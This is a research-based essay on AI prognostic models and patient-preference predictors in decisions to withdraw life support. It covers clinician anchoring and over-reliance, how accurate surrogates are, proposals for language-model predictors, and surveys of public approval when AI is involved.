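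Prince and colleagues report that doctors sometimes tell patients that treatment is futile when the main reason for stopping is that it uses too many resources. An algorithm could make that reason harder to notice. If a developer adds a cost *K* for occupying an intensive care bed, the threshold becomes (*C* + *K*)/(*B* + *C*). For the second patient, with *B* at 9 and *C* at 1, a bed cost of one unit raises the threshold from 10% to 20%. At an 11% chance of recovery, the recommendation changes from continue to withdraw, although her prognosis and values have not changed.

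Prince and colleagues mention a design that would rank patients by cost and by likelihood of success, then multiply the two ranks. A patient's position would depend on who else was in the ranking. *The regulation of artificial intelligence in intensive care units* identifies fairness as a main ethical challenge for systems that affect several patients at once. Rationing can be justified when there are more patients than beds, but Prince and colleagues want to keep it separate from other reasons for stopping treatment, and say that people with the relevant authority must decide. A system could show the result with and without *K*. If the two results differed, the team would know that it was rationing and could tell the family.

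### Whether a more accurate model deserves deference

If a model consistently predicted recovery better than doctors did, ignoring it would be hard to defend. Prince and colleagues cite evidence that doctors' prognoses near the end of life are often inaccurate, and they see superior accuracy as a reason to include a model's estimate. They argue that AI must be at least as accurate as the alternatives to be used in these decisions, but that this accuracy isn't sufficient to justify using it. Patients might, for example, prefer their relatives to decide even if a model would be more accurate.

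Present evidence doesn't justify much deference to these predictions. *Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care*, a narrative review, finds that models often outperform conventional scores on past data, but finds no definitive evidence that they improve survival. Past withdrawals can also inflate the models' measured accuracy. The standard of proof should rise with the possible harm. *When Is It Safe to Introduce an AI System Into Healthcare?* proposes classifying systems by the likelihood, nature and uncertainty of their harms and benefits, with human oversight in proportion to the risk. A model that could contribute to a mistaken withdrawal would need much closer oversight than one that schedules scans.

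A model that predicts better than doctors on average can still do worse for a particular patient if her doctors have information that the model doesn't use. If the invented woman pulls her hand away from a painful stimulus and the model has no input for that sign, her doctors have a specific reason to raise their estimate of her chances. A general feeling that she will do better than predicted is a weaker reason, particularly if such feelings have often been wrong.

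Prince and colleagues worry that a model could turn a disagreement between the family and the doctor into a three-way dispute. Often, though, the doctor's and the model's estimates will lead to the same decision. If the doctor estimates a 5% chance of recovery and the model 0.5%, both estimates favour withdrawal for a patient who would want at least a 10% chance. For a patient who would accept 1%, the doctor's estimate favours continuing treatment and the model's favours withdrawal. The team should then continue treatment while it investigates why the estimates differ, because it can still withdraw life support later if the model turns out to be right.

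## Keeping the clinicians' judgement independent of the model

A team can investigate why its estimate differs from the model's only if it has formed an estimate of its own. In the invented hospital it may not do so, because the flag is in the woman's record from the fourth day, and any doctor who opens the record reads "poor outcome expected" before examining her. Suppose a doctor signs the order to withdraw life support without checking whether the flag was right, and would have continued treatment on the same findings if there had been no flag. The model has then in effect made the decision, even if the hospital satisfies every legal rule that requires a human to decide.

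### How a doctor can decide in name only

One cause is anchoring, the tendency to start from the first number seen and adjust it too little. Without the model, the woman's doctor might have estimated a 15% chance of recovery. After seeing the model's 1.1%, the doctor might notice a favourable sign and raise the figure only to 4%. (These estimates are invented too.) The 4% feels like an independent judgement because the doctor has adjusted the model's figure.

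Over-reliance means following a system's output without the checks its known error rate calls for. A doctor who accepts a prediction because the shift is busy is over-relying on it, unlike one who first rules out lingering sedatives and finds two recognised signs of a poor outcome. Time pressure should be easier to avoid here than in emergency surgery, since withdrawal after a cardiac arrest rarely has to happen within the hour. Much of the pressure probably comes from workload, which the hospital can change.

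Disagreeing with a model can also be harder to defend than agreeing with it. Bruun, White and colleagues (2022) note in *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death in advanced cancer* that doctors may seek advice to share responsibility, or because they worry about the consequences of an inaccurate prediction. A doctor who withdraws life support after a hopeless prediction can cite it, while one who continues treatment may have to explain why if the patient survives with a severe disability. A mistaken withdrawal stays hidden because the patient dies. A doctor who fears blame therefore has a reason to agree with a hopeless prediction.

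Colleagues can add to this pressure. Thoral and colleagues cite a study of doctors' networks that suggests peers have at least a modest influence on end-of-life decisions. The percentages in the Amsterdam system could make a doctor reluctant to join a small minority.

Clinicians can also make the opposite error and ignore a sound prediction. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* (Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou, 2022) reviews experiments in which people usually gave advice too little weight, whether it came from a person or an algorithm. It describes three likely reasons: people anchor on their own first estimate, know their own reasons but not the adviser's, and are overconfident.

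In intensive care, ignoring a sound prediction of a poor outcome could lead to weeks of treatment that the patient would have refused, while ignoring a sound prediction of recovery could lead to an avoidable death. *Burying our mistakes* cites research suggesting that doctors tend to be too pessimistic after brain injury, so a hospital that only teaches its staff to distrust models might lose some patients whom a model could have helped save.

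### Experiments on clinicians' estimates

Bruun and colleagues tested whether clinicians treat the same advice differently when they think it comes from an algorithm. Their online trial included 283 palliative care doctors, nurses and other staff, nearly all in Britain. Participants each read five summaries based on real patients with advanced cancer and estimated each patient's chance of surviving two weeks. They then saw a second estimate and could revise their own.

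Half the participants believed the second estimate came from PiPS-B14, a validated prognostic algorithm. The others believed it came from a clinician of another profession (a nurse for the doctors, a doctor for everyone else). But both groups saw the same figures, all from the algorithm.

The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the advice. The weight of advice is (*f* − *i*)/(*a* − *i*), where *i* is the initial estimate, *a* the advice and *f* the final estimate. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, and 1 means adopting it completely. Someone who starts at 60%, sees advice of 90% and finishes at 72% has moved 12 of the 30 points towards the advice, a weight of 0.4. The average weight was 0.44 when the advice supposedly came from an algorithm and 0.31 when it supposedly came from a colleague. The difference was 0.12 in the main analysis, with a confidence interval from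 0.07 to 0.18, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

A gap of that size could change a decision. Suppose the invented woman would want life support only if her chance of recovery was at least 10%. Her doctor starts at 15% and then sees an estimate of 1.1%. If the doctor gives that estimate a weight of 0.31, they finish at 10.7%, which favours continuing. On the same evidence, a weight of 0.44 would bring the figure down to 8.9%, which favours withdrawal.

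The weight of 0.44 that clinicians gave the algorithm doesn't show that they trusted it too much, because it measures only how far they moved towards its estimate. Pálfi and colleagues explain that when an adviser is as accurate as the person taking the advice, averaging the two estimates is the most accurate policy, which corresponds to a weight of 0.5. The algorithm group had read that PiPS-B14 was about as accurate as a doctor or nurse, so 0.44 was close to the ideal. By that standard, the clearer mistake was giving too little weight to advice from colleagues. The statement about accuracy may also explain part of the gap between the groups, since the trial's description mentions no similar statement for the other group.

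The trial is only indirect evidence about withdrawal. The patients were summaries on a screen, and participants estimated survival over two weeks without making any decision about treatment. Doctors also tend to be too optimistic about survival in advanced cancer, whereas after brain injury the worry is that they are too pessimistic. The advice was mostly encouraging, with an average 76% chance of survival, and participants' estimates rose from 65% to 69%. (The paper describes the advice in one place as a chance of death, but the results fit a chance of survival.) Clinicians might respond differently to a prediction that supports stopping treatment.

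People with longer experience in palliative care were only slightly less influenced by advice. They gave it a weight of about 0.36, compared with 0.43 among those with five years or less, and both groups favoured the algorithm by a similar margin. Doctors gave the algorithm a weight of 0.40 and an estimate attributed to a nurse 0.27. This could matter in intensive care if a nurse who has watched a patient for 12 hours disagrees with a model.

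Pálfi and colleagues studied British general practitioners who used a calculator that estimates the risk of bowel cancer. On average, the doctors gave the calculator and their own judgement equal weight, and the calculator's influence didn't fall much when the two conflicted. In an earlier interview study, experienced general practitioners had said they ignored an algorithm that contradicted them. Clinicians may therefore be poor judges of how much a model influences them.

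People can learn how much weight an adviser deserves if they find out who was right. In a general-knowledge experiment that Pálfi and colleagues describe, participants gave good advisers a weight of 0.52 and poor ones 0.26. Doctors who withdraw life support because a model predicts a hopeless outcome get no such feedback, so experience with the model won't necessarily teach them when to doubt it.

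Doctors who revise a prognosis don't always change what they do. Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy*, gave 51 American oncologists three invented cases of advanced lung cancer. The oncologists estimated life expectancy, then saw a prediction from a hypothetical machine-learning model and estimated it again. The share of accurate estimates rose from 54.9% to 75.8%. Yet the oncologists changed only 1.3% of their recommendations about advance care planning (discussing the patient's wishes for future treatment) and 0.7% of those about referral to palliative care.

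The gain in accuracy was partly due to the study's design. An estimate counted as accurate if it was within a third of a reference figure, and the model's predictions in months were ranges centred on that figure. When the model only compared a patient with the doctor's other patients, accuracy hardly improved. Doctors' recommendations did not change, but they had little room to, since doctors had already recommended care planning for 98% of the cases with a poor prognosis. Parikh and colleagues suggest that the new estimates may not have crossed the threshold at which an oncologist would act differently. A model might similarly have no effect on most decisions about withdrawing life support but a large effect on those near the threshold.

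### Experiments on stopping treatment

Two experiments have tested whether a prognostic score changes recommendations to limit or stop treatment after a brain injury. For *Variability in physician prognosis and recommendations after intracerebral hemorrhage* (2016), Zahuranec, Fagerlin and colleagues sent American neurologists and neurosurgeons two invented cases of bleeding in the brain and analysed replies from 742 of them. Half the surveys also gave the patient's chance of regaining independence within 90 days, according to a validated score. The doctors recommended treatment on a six-point scale from comfort care to full treatment.

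| Chance of independence shown | Effect on the odds of recommending more limited treatment |
|---|---|
| 0% | 61% higher (interval 12% to 133% higher) |
| 13% | No effect |
| 66% | 38% lower (interval 12% to 57% lower) |

So the score influenced doctors in both directions. A hopeful score made them less willing to limit treatment, so a good model could prevent premature withdrawals. The effect of the 0% figure was less certain than the table suggests, because it weakened to a trend when the researchers reduced the scale to two categories, limited and full treatment. Zahuranec and colleagues also warn that past limits on treatment may have biased such scores.

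In *Surgical decision making in the setting of severe traumatic brain injury* (2020), Williamson, Ryser and colleagues addressed withdrawal more directly by offering comfort care, defined as withdrawing or withholding life support, as a separate choice. At a conference, 139 neurosurgeons read about two invented patients with severe head injuries. Some also saw estimates from CRASH, an online risk calculator, which gave each patient a 93% risk of death, a vegetative state or severe disability at six months.

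For a 77-year-old whose pupils still reacted to light, 9 of 70 surgeons who saw the calculator's estimates chose comfort care (13%), compared with 2 of 68 who did not see them (3%). The odds were 5.4 times as high, but the confidence interval was wide (1.1 to 26) because so few surgeons chose comfort care. For a 60-year-old with fixed, dilated pupils, the figures were 32% and 21%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Surgeons may have learned less from the estimates in this case because they already expected the patient to do badly.

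Both experiments suggest that a prediction can affect decisions about life support, but they used conventional scores, and neither concerned a comatose patient several days after a cardiac arrest. Because they compared different groups of doctors, they can't show whether any one doctor deferred to the number or weighed it carefully. No published experiment appears to have tested how a machine-learning prediction affects the decision to withdraw life support from a patient like the hypothetical woman.

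Doctors' judgements without a model also varied widely. In the survey by Zahuranec and colleagues, their predictions of the chance of death within 30 days ranged from 0% to 100% for two of the four versions of the patients. Protecting clinicians' independence therefore isn't enough to make a decision reliable, because it also leaves their mistakes uncorrected.

### Forecasts and alerts in working hospitals

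Researchers gave doctors statistical forecasts long before machine learning reached hospitals. The best-known attempt is SUPPORT, an American trial published in 1995, in which doctors received prognostic estimates for seriously ill hospital patients. Specially trained nurses also encouraged them to discuss the patient's wishes. The combination didn't change the timing of do-not-resuscitate orders or shorten the time patients spent in intensive care before they died. Giving doctors a forecast therefore doesn't necessarily change how they treat a patient.

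More recent programmes alert clinicians to patients with a high risk of death so that somebody talks to these patients about their values and goals. Parikh and colleagues report that such programmes have had varied effects on care planning. The gains were modest in a cancer trial at the University of Pennsylvania. According to Medical Xpress' *Nudging both clinicians and patients may increase serious illness conversations* (2024), Samuel Takvorian and colleagues tested additions to a system that had already sent clinicians text reminders about high-risk patients for two years.

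The trial tested two additions to the reminders. One compared clinicians with their peers, and the other gave patients a questionnaire to prepare them for the conversation. *Clinician and patient directed communication strategies* reports that neither increased recorded conversations alone, but the two together did so marginally. Because the comparison group also received the reminders, the trial doesn't show how much the reminders achieved. It measured conversations, not the withdrawal of life support, and the same alert could have very different consequences for a patient on a ventilator.

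A larger trial in intensive care didn't use a model's predictions. *Nudging clinicians to promote serious illness communication for critically ill patients* (Courtright, Singh and colleagues, 2025) covers 3,500 hospital stays across 17 intensive care units. The patients had a chronic serious illness and had spent at least 48 hours on a ventilator. Some clinicians had to record the patient's likely functional state in six months. Others had to record whether they had offered comfort-focused care, or why they hadn't, and a third group had to do both.

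Recording a prognosis alone had no detectable effect on any outcome. The prompt about comfort care led to earlier comfort-care orders (after 3.6 days instead of 4.5) and more discharges to a hospice (10.9% instead of 7.3%). Hospital deaths didn't differ detectably. A routine form can therefore lead doctors to change the aim of care sooner without giving them new information about the patient. If the invented hospital displayed "poor outcome expected" above a box asking whether the team had offered comfort care, it would be hard to know whether the prediction or the question had influenced the doctors.

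### What clinicians report about these tools

In September 2025, Coelho, O'Phelan and colleagues, in *Providers' Perceptions of AI Integration in Withdrawal of Life-Sustaining Treatment*, surveyed 38 clinicians who might use such models in neurological intensive care, mostly senior doctors and residents. About 65% thought AI tools could help in discussions about withdrawal and the goals of care, and 87% were concerned about over-reliance, so at least half must have held both views.

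The most common expected benefit was less variation between clinicians (58%), followed by a more accurate prognosis (45%). Respondents also hoped that the tools would reduce human bias (42%), support less experienced staff (39%) and speed up decisions (32%), though speed is a doubtful benefit when waiting is the usual safeguard. Besides over-reliance, 76% were concerned about errors in the existing data and publications, and 58% thought that families might distrust the tools. The survey is small and comes from a conference abstract that the journal didn't review. It also recorded respondents' fears, which may not match how they behave.

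Other studies find that clinicians make little use of the simpler tools they already have. In *'We Have Guidelines, but We Can Also Be Artists'*, a focus-group study of 21 doctors in neurology and rehabilitation, only one reported using a particular stroke score in practice, although most knew of it. One doctor suggested that scores might reduce cognitive bias. *The aggressiveness of neurotrauma practitioners*, an international survey, found that many doctors who treat head injuries hadn't heard of IMPACT, a risk calculator. Most of those who knew it used it to help them talk with families, and few said it strongly influenced care.

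Bruun and colleagues summarise research in which clinicians described using prognostic models to confirm their own predictions, to correct an impression or to settle a disagreement. Confirmation most needs an independent estimate, because a doctor who saw the model's prediction first can't honestly say that it confirmed their own. Using the model to settle a disagreement is risky because a junior colleague may be right about something the model doesn't include, such as a brief response to a voice during the night.

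Interviews about palliative care models point to a different obstacle, which is lack of trust. Parikh and colleagues cite research in which the black-box nature of predictions may have reduced clinicians' trust and made them less likely to use the models. Doctors may therefore reject a good prediction because they can't see the reasons for it. They may also accept a bad one if they have no time to look for the reasons.

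### An order of consultation

The invented hospital could reduce both errors by changing when its doctors see the prediction:

1. The responsible doctor examines the patient and records an estimated chance of recovery, using the model's definition of a poor outcome. The doctor also notes the main findings on each side and what is known about the patient's wishes.
2. The system then reveals the model's estimate and the evidence for its accuracy in similar patients.
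3. The doctor explains any difference between the two estimates. A doctor who adopts the model's figure has to give a reason, just like one who rejects it.
4. If an unexplained difference could change the decision, the team seeks a second opinion or continues treatment for an agreed period.

To keep the doctor's judgement independent, the hospital has to keep the model's prediction out of the record until the doctor has entered an estimate. It should also preserve that first estimate so that reviewers can see how much the doctor changed it after seeing the prediction. Doctors may be deferring to the model if nearly all their final estimates match its prediction, or ignoring it if they never change their estimates.

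Suppose the model's estimate for the invented woman is 1.1%, but her doctor records 15% because the woman pulled her hand away from a painful stimulus, a sign the model doesn't use. The team can repeat the examination and continue treatment. If the doctor's estimate rests only on a general impression, a colleague should examine her without seeing either estimate. If the doctor and model agree, the team still needs to check the recognised signs and the waiting period, because both estimates may depend on the same misleading EEG.

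The evidence for writing down an estimate first is limited. In the experiments by Bruun, Pálfi, Parikh and their colleagues, participants gave an estimate before seeing the advice. That let the researchers measure the advice's influence, but none of the three experiments compared this order with showing the advice first. Writing an estimate first should protect doctors from anchoring on the model, but it could make them cling to their own number instead. They therefore need to explain their reasoning whether they change their estimate or keep it.

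Recording a prognosis may itself also affect the decision. In *A scenario-based, randomized trial of patient values and functional prognosis* (2014), Turnbull, Krall and colleagues asked 630 American intensive care doctors whether they would raise the possibility of withdrawal with an invented patient's family. Doctors who had to record her likely function in three months were 49% more likely to say they would (interval 20% to 85%), although no one had given them a prediction. The trial by Courtright and colleagues found no comparable effect in real intensive care units, though it measured what happened to patients rather than what doctors intended to discuss.

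Turnbull and colleagues also varied the patient's values. In one version she wanted life support whatever her functional outcome, and in another she wanted it only if she had a reasonable chance of living independently. Her values had no detectable effect on whether doctors would raise withdrawal. Raising withdrawal isn't the same as recommending it, but the result is a good reason to put the patient's wishes on the form beside the prognosis. Nobody has shown that this would make doctors give those wishes more weight.

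The requirement to explain a difference is also untested in decisions about withdrawal. People discount advice partly because they can't see the adviser's reasons, which is a reasonable argument for the requirement. But the explanation can become a formality, particularly if the form has a tick-box for "clinical judgement". The hospital would learn more if the doctor named a finding that another doctor could check.

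Some evidence from cancer care supports second opinions. Bruun and colleagues report evidence that teams from several professions can improve prognostic accuracy somewhat, and that no prognostic tool has consistently done better than an estimate agreed by more than one profession. The colleague should form a view before hearing the first doctor's, or the second opinion may be anchored to the first. There is also some evidence for allowing more time. *Time-Limited Trials in Intensive Care Medicine* (2025) reviews 19 empirical studies and concludes that such trials allow a more accurate prognosis, because the team can observe how the patient responds to treatment. That evidence concerns intensive care in general, not cases where a doctor's prognosis differs from a model's.

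Nobody appears to have tested the four steps together. A fair test would randomly assign doctors to see a model's prediction before or after recording their own estimate, and would include both correct and incorrect predictions. Existing simulation studies have suitable methods. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* gave doctors safe and unsafe AI recommendations for simulated patients with sepsis, and *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems* asked 32 doctors to make rapid triage decisions with AI advice. A similar study of withdrawing life support would need to count how often doctors accepted a false prediction of a poor outcome and how often they rejected a correct one. If showing the prediction later reduced the first error only by increasing the second, the hospital would have to decide which error it was more willing to risk.

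## Talking with the family about the prediction and the patient's wishes

Even with an estimate they can defend, the hypothetical woman's doctors don't know whether she would want treatment to continue at those odds. Suppose she left no advance directive and her son speaks for her. Asking him "What do you want us to do?" is a bad way to start the conversation, because he may answer with his own wishes instead of hers.

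### What the surrogate has to do

Under the substituted judgment standard, a surrogate tries to make the decision the patient would have made. A son might want every possible week with his mother and still report that she would have refused life support. Doctors can tell him that they are asking for evidence of what she would have wanted, which may be easier to bear than thinking he is choosing whether she dies.

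The standard concerns her settled values, which may differ from what she would have said in a moment of panic. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a patient whose morbid fear of needles stopped them from accepting an intravenous drug. A surrogate shouldn't refuse the drug because of that fear alone if it serves what the patient cares about.

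*Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78% of surrogates focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences. It also cites a review in which relatives predicted more accurately when researchers told them to use substituted judgment, which means choosing as the patient would. The doctor's wording therefore probably matters. The doctor could ask, "If your mother could sit here and listen to us, what would she say?" and then ask what she has said or done that suggests this answer. The surrogate should feel free to say he doesn't know.

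### How often surrogates are right

A comatose patient can't say whether a surrogate has judged their wishes correctly, so researchers use imagined situations. People say which treatments they would want, and their surrogates separately predict their answers. In one scenario, the person's heart stops after a stroke has left them in a coma and on a ventilator for months.

*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* summarises 16 such studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates were right about 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient did no better than the next of kin, and earlier discussion of the patient's wishes didn't improve accuracy. Several studies found that doctors did even worse. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a later review, gives a similar median of 71%, but results ranged from 33% to 100%.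 One of its studies found higher accuracy among pairs who had talked beforehand, so the evidence on discussion is mixed.

A high rate of agreement can also make surrogates look better informed than they are. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 patient-surrogate pairs considered whether the patient would want a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke, and 96% agreed. But 97.5% of the patients wanted the drug, and 97.5% of the surrogates predicted that they would. Surrogates who said yes at that rate without knowing anything about the patient would have agreed with the patient 95.1% of the time. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is (96 − 95.1) / (100 − 95.1), or 0.18, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

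In *I Wish I Knew*, Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025) asked 667 Swiss respondents aged 50 or over about a situation close to the invented woman's. The respondents' partners answered the same survey. If an accident, stroke or heart attack left them unable to make decisions and doctors thought they were unlikely to regain that ability, 94.6% said they would forgo all life-prolonging measures. When respondents predicted their partners' answers, 81.3% were right, 8.4% were wrong and the rest had no idea.

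A stranger who predicted refusal every time would therefore have scored higher than the partners did. But the stranger would have been wrong about the roughly one person in 20 who wanted treatment, and in a real hospital those mistakes could be fatal. Surrogates may be most useful for recognising these people, and an overall accuracy figure doesn't show how often they do.

People's confidence that they know their partner's wishes is only a weak guide to whether they do. About 82% of the respondents thought they knew their partner's wishes about medical treatment rather well or very well. They scored higher than those who felt unsure, but only by about half a question out of three. Among all respondents, 27.3% were wrong about whether their partner would want resuscitation. Meier and colleagues also cite evidence that surrogates tend to project their own preferences onto the patient, and that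 during the COVID-19 pandemic they often chose more aggressive treatment than the patient wanted.

These studies tested people who were mostly calm and had no decision to make. A frightened son might do worse, or he might remember things he wouldn't have thought of while filling in a questionnaire. The doctors can't tell from the 68% which is true of him, so they need to hear the evidence behind his answer.

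### Whether a patient's wishes stay the same

Even if the family accurately remembers what the woman said, her wishes may have changed since. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* reports that goals and preferences change, based on newer research that asks people more often and over longer periods. Earlier reviews concluded that preferences were stable, but they relied on studies that asked people only twice within a short time. One explanation for the changes is projection bias, the tendency to assume that we will want the same things when our health is different.

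*The stability of care preferences following acute illness* followed frail older people for 24 weeks and asked how important six aims of care were to them. At least 80% gave stable answers about each of five aims, such as being comfortable and remaining independent. Only 33 of 54 people (61%) gave stable answers about extending life, the aim that matters most in a decision about withdrawing life support. The study is small, and *Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time* notes that most research of this kind covers white people living at home in North America or Europe.

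People may also come to accept a condition they had rejected in advance. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* describes a study in which most of the seriously ill patients rated needing a breathing tube, a feeding tube or care from others as no better than death. Some of them might still have accepted a tube for a week if it gave them a fair chance of going home.

If a patient's son says "She told me she never wanted to be on a machine", the doctors should ask when she said it and what she had in mind. A remark made last year, after she had watched a friend spend months on a ventilator, is more relevant to her present situation than one made at 40 during a television drama. Her medical record may not show what she wanted. The review of very old patients cites a study in which patients' stated preferences matched the orders in their records only 30.2% of the time.

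### Predicting wishes from people like the patient

Because surrogates are often wrong, some researchers want to give them a second source of evidence. The first preference predictors rely on what similar people say they would want. A doctor would enter the patient's condition, prognosis, age, sex, religion and so on, and the program would show, for example, that 90% of such people would refuse a ventilator.

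*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made* tested a crude version that ignored personal characteristics. It predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if they had at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate. The rule was right in 78.5% of cases, and surrogates were right in 78.4% of the same cases. Both did better than the usual 68%, probably because the scenarios were easier.

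Under such a rule, the hypothetical woman would want treatment if her chance of an acceptable outcome were 1.1% but not if it were 0.9%, although nobody's values change that abruptly. The doctors also couldn't apply the rule using the 1.1% from their prognostic model, because the model counts severe disability as a poor outcome, while the rule accepts it if she can think and communicate. Her chance of an outcome the rule accepts is therefore probably higher than 1.1%.

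*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) presents the first predictor built with machine learning. It uses survey data from 1,811 Swiss people to predict whether a person would want resuscitation if their heart or breathing stopped. One of its three models uses only demographic data, another uses information that a hospital record would probably contain, and the third adds details of the person's preferences. The best accuracy was 70.6%, and all three models were more accurate than the participants' partners.

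The improvement is smaller than it sounds. In the sample that Meier and colleagues drew from the same Swiss survey, 63.3% wanted resuscitation, so always predicting "yes" would have been right that often. A model with 70.6% accuracy is wrong 29.4% of the time, while 27.3% of respondents misjudged their partner's wish. The samples differ, but part of the models' advantage may come from partners who said they had no idea, and in a real decision it is safer to admit that than to give a wrong answer with confidence.

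Whether to resuscitate is also a different question from whether to withdraw a ventilator after four days in a coma. Almost everyone in the Swiss survey gave the same answer to the question closer to withdrawal, so a predictor would add little unless it could identify the few who disagreed. Developers should therefore report how often a predictor wrongly predicts that someone would refuse treatment, just as they report false positives for a prognostic model.

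Ferrario, Göcking and colleagues (2025), in *Patient preference predictors revisited*, point out that no hospital has adopted a preference predictor in the 18 years since researchers first proposed one. In their view, the design is to blame because the predictors are elaborate substitutes for advance directives, giving a few general preferences and ignoring the setting, the time available and the people involved. After a severe brain injury, the prognosis may change from day to day, so a single answer to "Would she want a ventilator?" isn't much use.

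### Predicting wishes from the patient's own words

Critics of the early predictors objected that a statistic about similar people doesn't respect the patient as an individual. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) responded in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* by proposing a version built on a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Developers would train it further on material by or about the patient, such as emails, blog posts, health records, questionnaires and recorded interviews. Doctors or relatives could then describe the situation and ask it what the patient would have wanted.

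The model's output could also include reasons. In an example that Earp and colleagues quote, the output cites an email from 1990 in which a man called John wrote that he would never want to live like a friend's father, who couldn't communicate after a stroke. Relatives could read the email and judge whether it fits the present case. That is an advantage over a percentage, provided the email exists and isn't taken out of context.

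Earp and colleagues haven't yet completed and tested a detailed prototype. They are encouraged by a study that used two-hour interviews to build simulations of 1,052 people. The simulations matched people's answers to a general social survey about 85% as consistently as people matched their own answers two weeks later. Their accuracy was therefore lower than 85%. If people repeated 80% of their own answers (an invented figure), the simulations would match 68%. Earp and colleagues suggest that 85% accuracy would be much better than most surrogates achieve, but they are only hoping that a future system will reach it. The survey also wasn't about medical choices.

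The case for building a predictor of patients' wishes is strongest where the alternatives are poor. Many people never write an advance directive, and decades of effort have done little to change that. A predictor could draw on material from recent weeks when the family had lost touch with the patient. It might also relieve a surrogate who feels solely responsible. If the prediction differed from his answer, he might notice that grief or finances had influenced him.

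Earp and colleagues also answer many objections. People may not want anyone to search their emails, so they should give permission in advance where possible, and a hospital could run the model on its own computers. Social media posts show how someone wants to appear, but people may also present themselves favourably when they discuss future care with a doctor. The model's answer may change with the phrasing of the question, so developers would have to test for this. These replies are reasonable, but most describe work that remains to be done.

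Two objections are harder to answer. The first is that a language model may default to the most common view in its original training data, and so get the wishes of an unusual patient wrong. Earp and colleagues regard this as a technical problem, but nobody can check the prediction for a patient who never regains consciousness. The second is that a prediction may put pressure on the family. A son who reads that there is a 90% chance his mother would refuse treatment may feel that he has to disprove it. Earp and colleagues would make the predictor optional, explain to families that it is only one source of evidence, and leave the doctors and surrogates responsible. One of their reviewers replied that families might feel obliged to use even an optional predictor. Earp and colleagues accept that risk and propose small, controlled trials first.

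Surrogates set a similar condition in *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* (Howard, Rivlin and colleagues, 2022). They liked the idea of predicting patients' preferences but wanted to decide for themselves how to use the predictions.

### A "social portrait" of a patient with nobody to speak for them

Some patients have no directive and nobody who knows their wishes. For them, Brender and colleagues (2024) suggest using AI to search recordings of the patient's earlier conversations with doctors, or to infer the patient's values from digital traces such as purchases and social media activity. Furlan, Zamperetti and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in end-of-life decision-making processes*, call the picture inferred from digital traces a "social portrait". Writing for the ethics committee of the Italian intensive care society SIAARTI, they recommend rejecting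 Brender and colleagues' proposal in its current form.

Some argue that people visit websites, buy things and join groups for many reasons that software may not detect, and that social media algorithms steer some of this behaviour. A woman who spends hours reading about assisted dying might support it, oppose it or be writing an essay. Recorded conversations are better evidence, but a transcript leaves out tone and pauses, and patients who know that others may review the recording might speak less freely. If a patient makes one clear request that differs from everything they said earlier, software that looks for a typical pattern could give it too little weight.

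Furlan and colleagues also worry that a tool meant to reconstruct the patient's wishes later could affect care by giving doctors a reason to postpone conversations about the end of life. Doctors often have too little training and time for these conversations. Italian law treats time spent communicating with a patient as time spent on care.

They also object that a portrait could contradict the family's account at a painful moment. That is a good reason not to use one when there is a family, but it doesn't apply to patients who have none. For these patients, Earp and colleagues find it hard to imagine anything better than a personalised predictor or something like it, although they accept that such patients are especially vulnerable and need institutional safeguards.

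Isolated patients leave less evidence of their wishes and have no one to say "That isn't like her at all." A software profile of a patient's wishes is therefore most dangerous, if mistaken, for the patients who seem to need it most. A narrower use would be easier to defend. A hospital with legal authority to search could use software to find explicit statements about treatment, which a person would then read in context, much like looking for a letter in a desk drawer. Inferring a wish to die from shopping habits is too speculative to justify withdrawing life support.

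### How people judge withdrawal by an AI

Families may care who or what recommended withdrawal, even when the recommendation is the same. *Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions* (Laakasuo, Kunnari and colleagues, 2025) tested this in eight experiments with 5,837 participants. Most participants read a story set in 2051, in which a man has been in a coma for five years after a traffic accident. A human or robot doctor concludes that he will most likely never wake, and withdraws or continues life support. Participants rated their moral approval of the decision from 1 to 7.

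| Decision | People in the experiment | Extra approval for humans (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal, English-speaking sample | 628 | 0.76 (0.48 to 1.04) |
| Withdrawal, Czech sample | 301 | 0.52 (0.14 to 0.90) |
| Withdrawal by two humans rather than a team with AI, Finnish sample | 285 | 0.57 (0.21 to 0.94) |
| The same comparison, English-speaking sample | 401 | 0.77 (0.45 to 1.08) |
| Withdrawal at a conscious patient's request | 830 | 0.29 (−0.11 to 0.70) |
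| Withdrawal, both doctors highly competent | 1,089 | 0.15 (−0.07 to 0.37) |
| Continuing life support, both doctors highly competent | 1,089 | 0.47 (0.24 to 0.71) |

In the team experiments, an AI made the recommendation and either a robot or a human doctor then decided. A further experiment with 1,154 people tested every combination of human and AI in the two roles. Approval of withdrawal was highest when humans filled both roles and lowest when AI filled both. Approval also fell when an AI only recommended withdrawal. When the decision was to continue life support, who recommended it and who decided had no detectable effect on approval. A hospital therefore can't assume that people will stop objecting to the AI's involvement if a human makes the final decision.

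The result is less clear for a conscious, terminally ill patient who felt that he was suffocating and repeatedly asked to die. There was no detectable gap between human and robot when the doctor withdrew the respirator, but the interval includes a gap of 0.70, about as large as in the first experiment. The gap remained when the doctor never started treatment, gave risky pain relief or used deep sedation to cause death. According to the paper's abstract, the gap also disappeared for a lethal injection, but that doesn't match these results.

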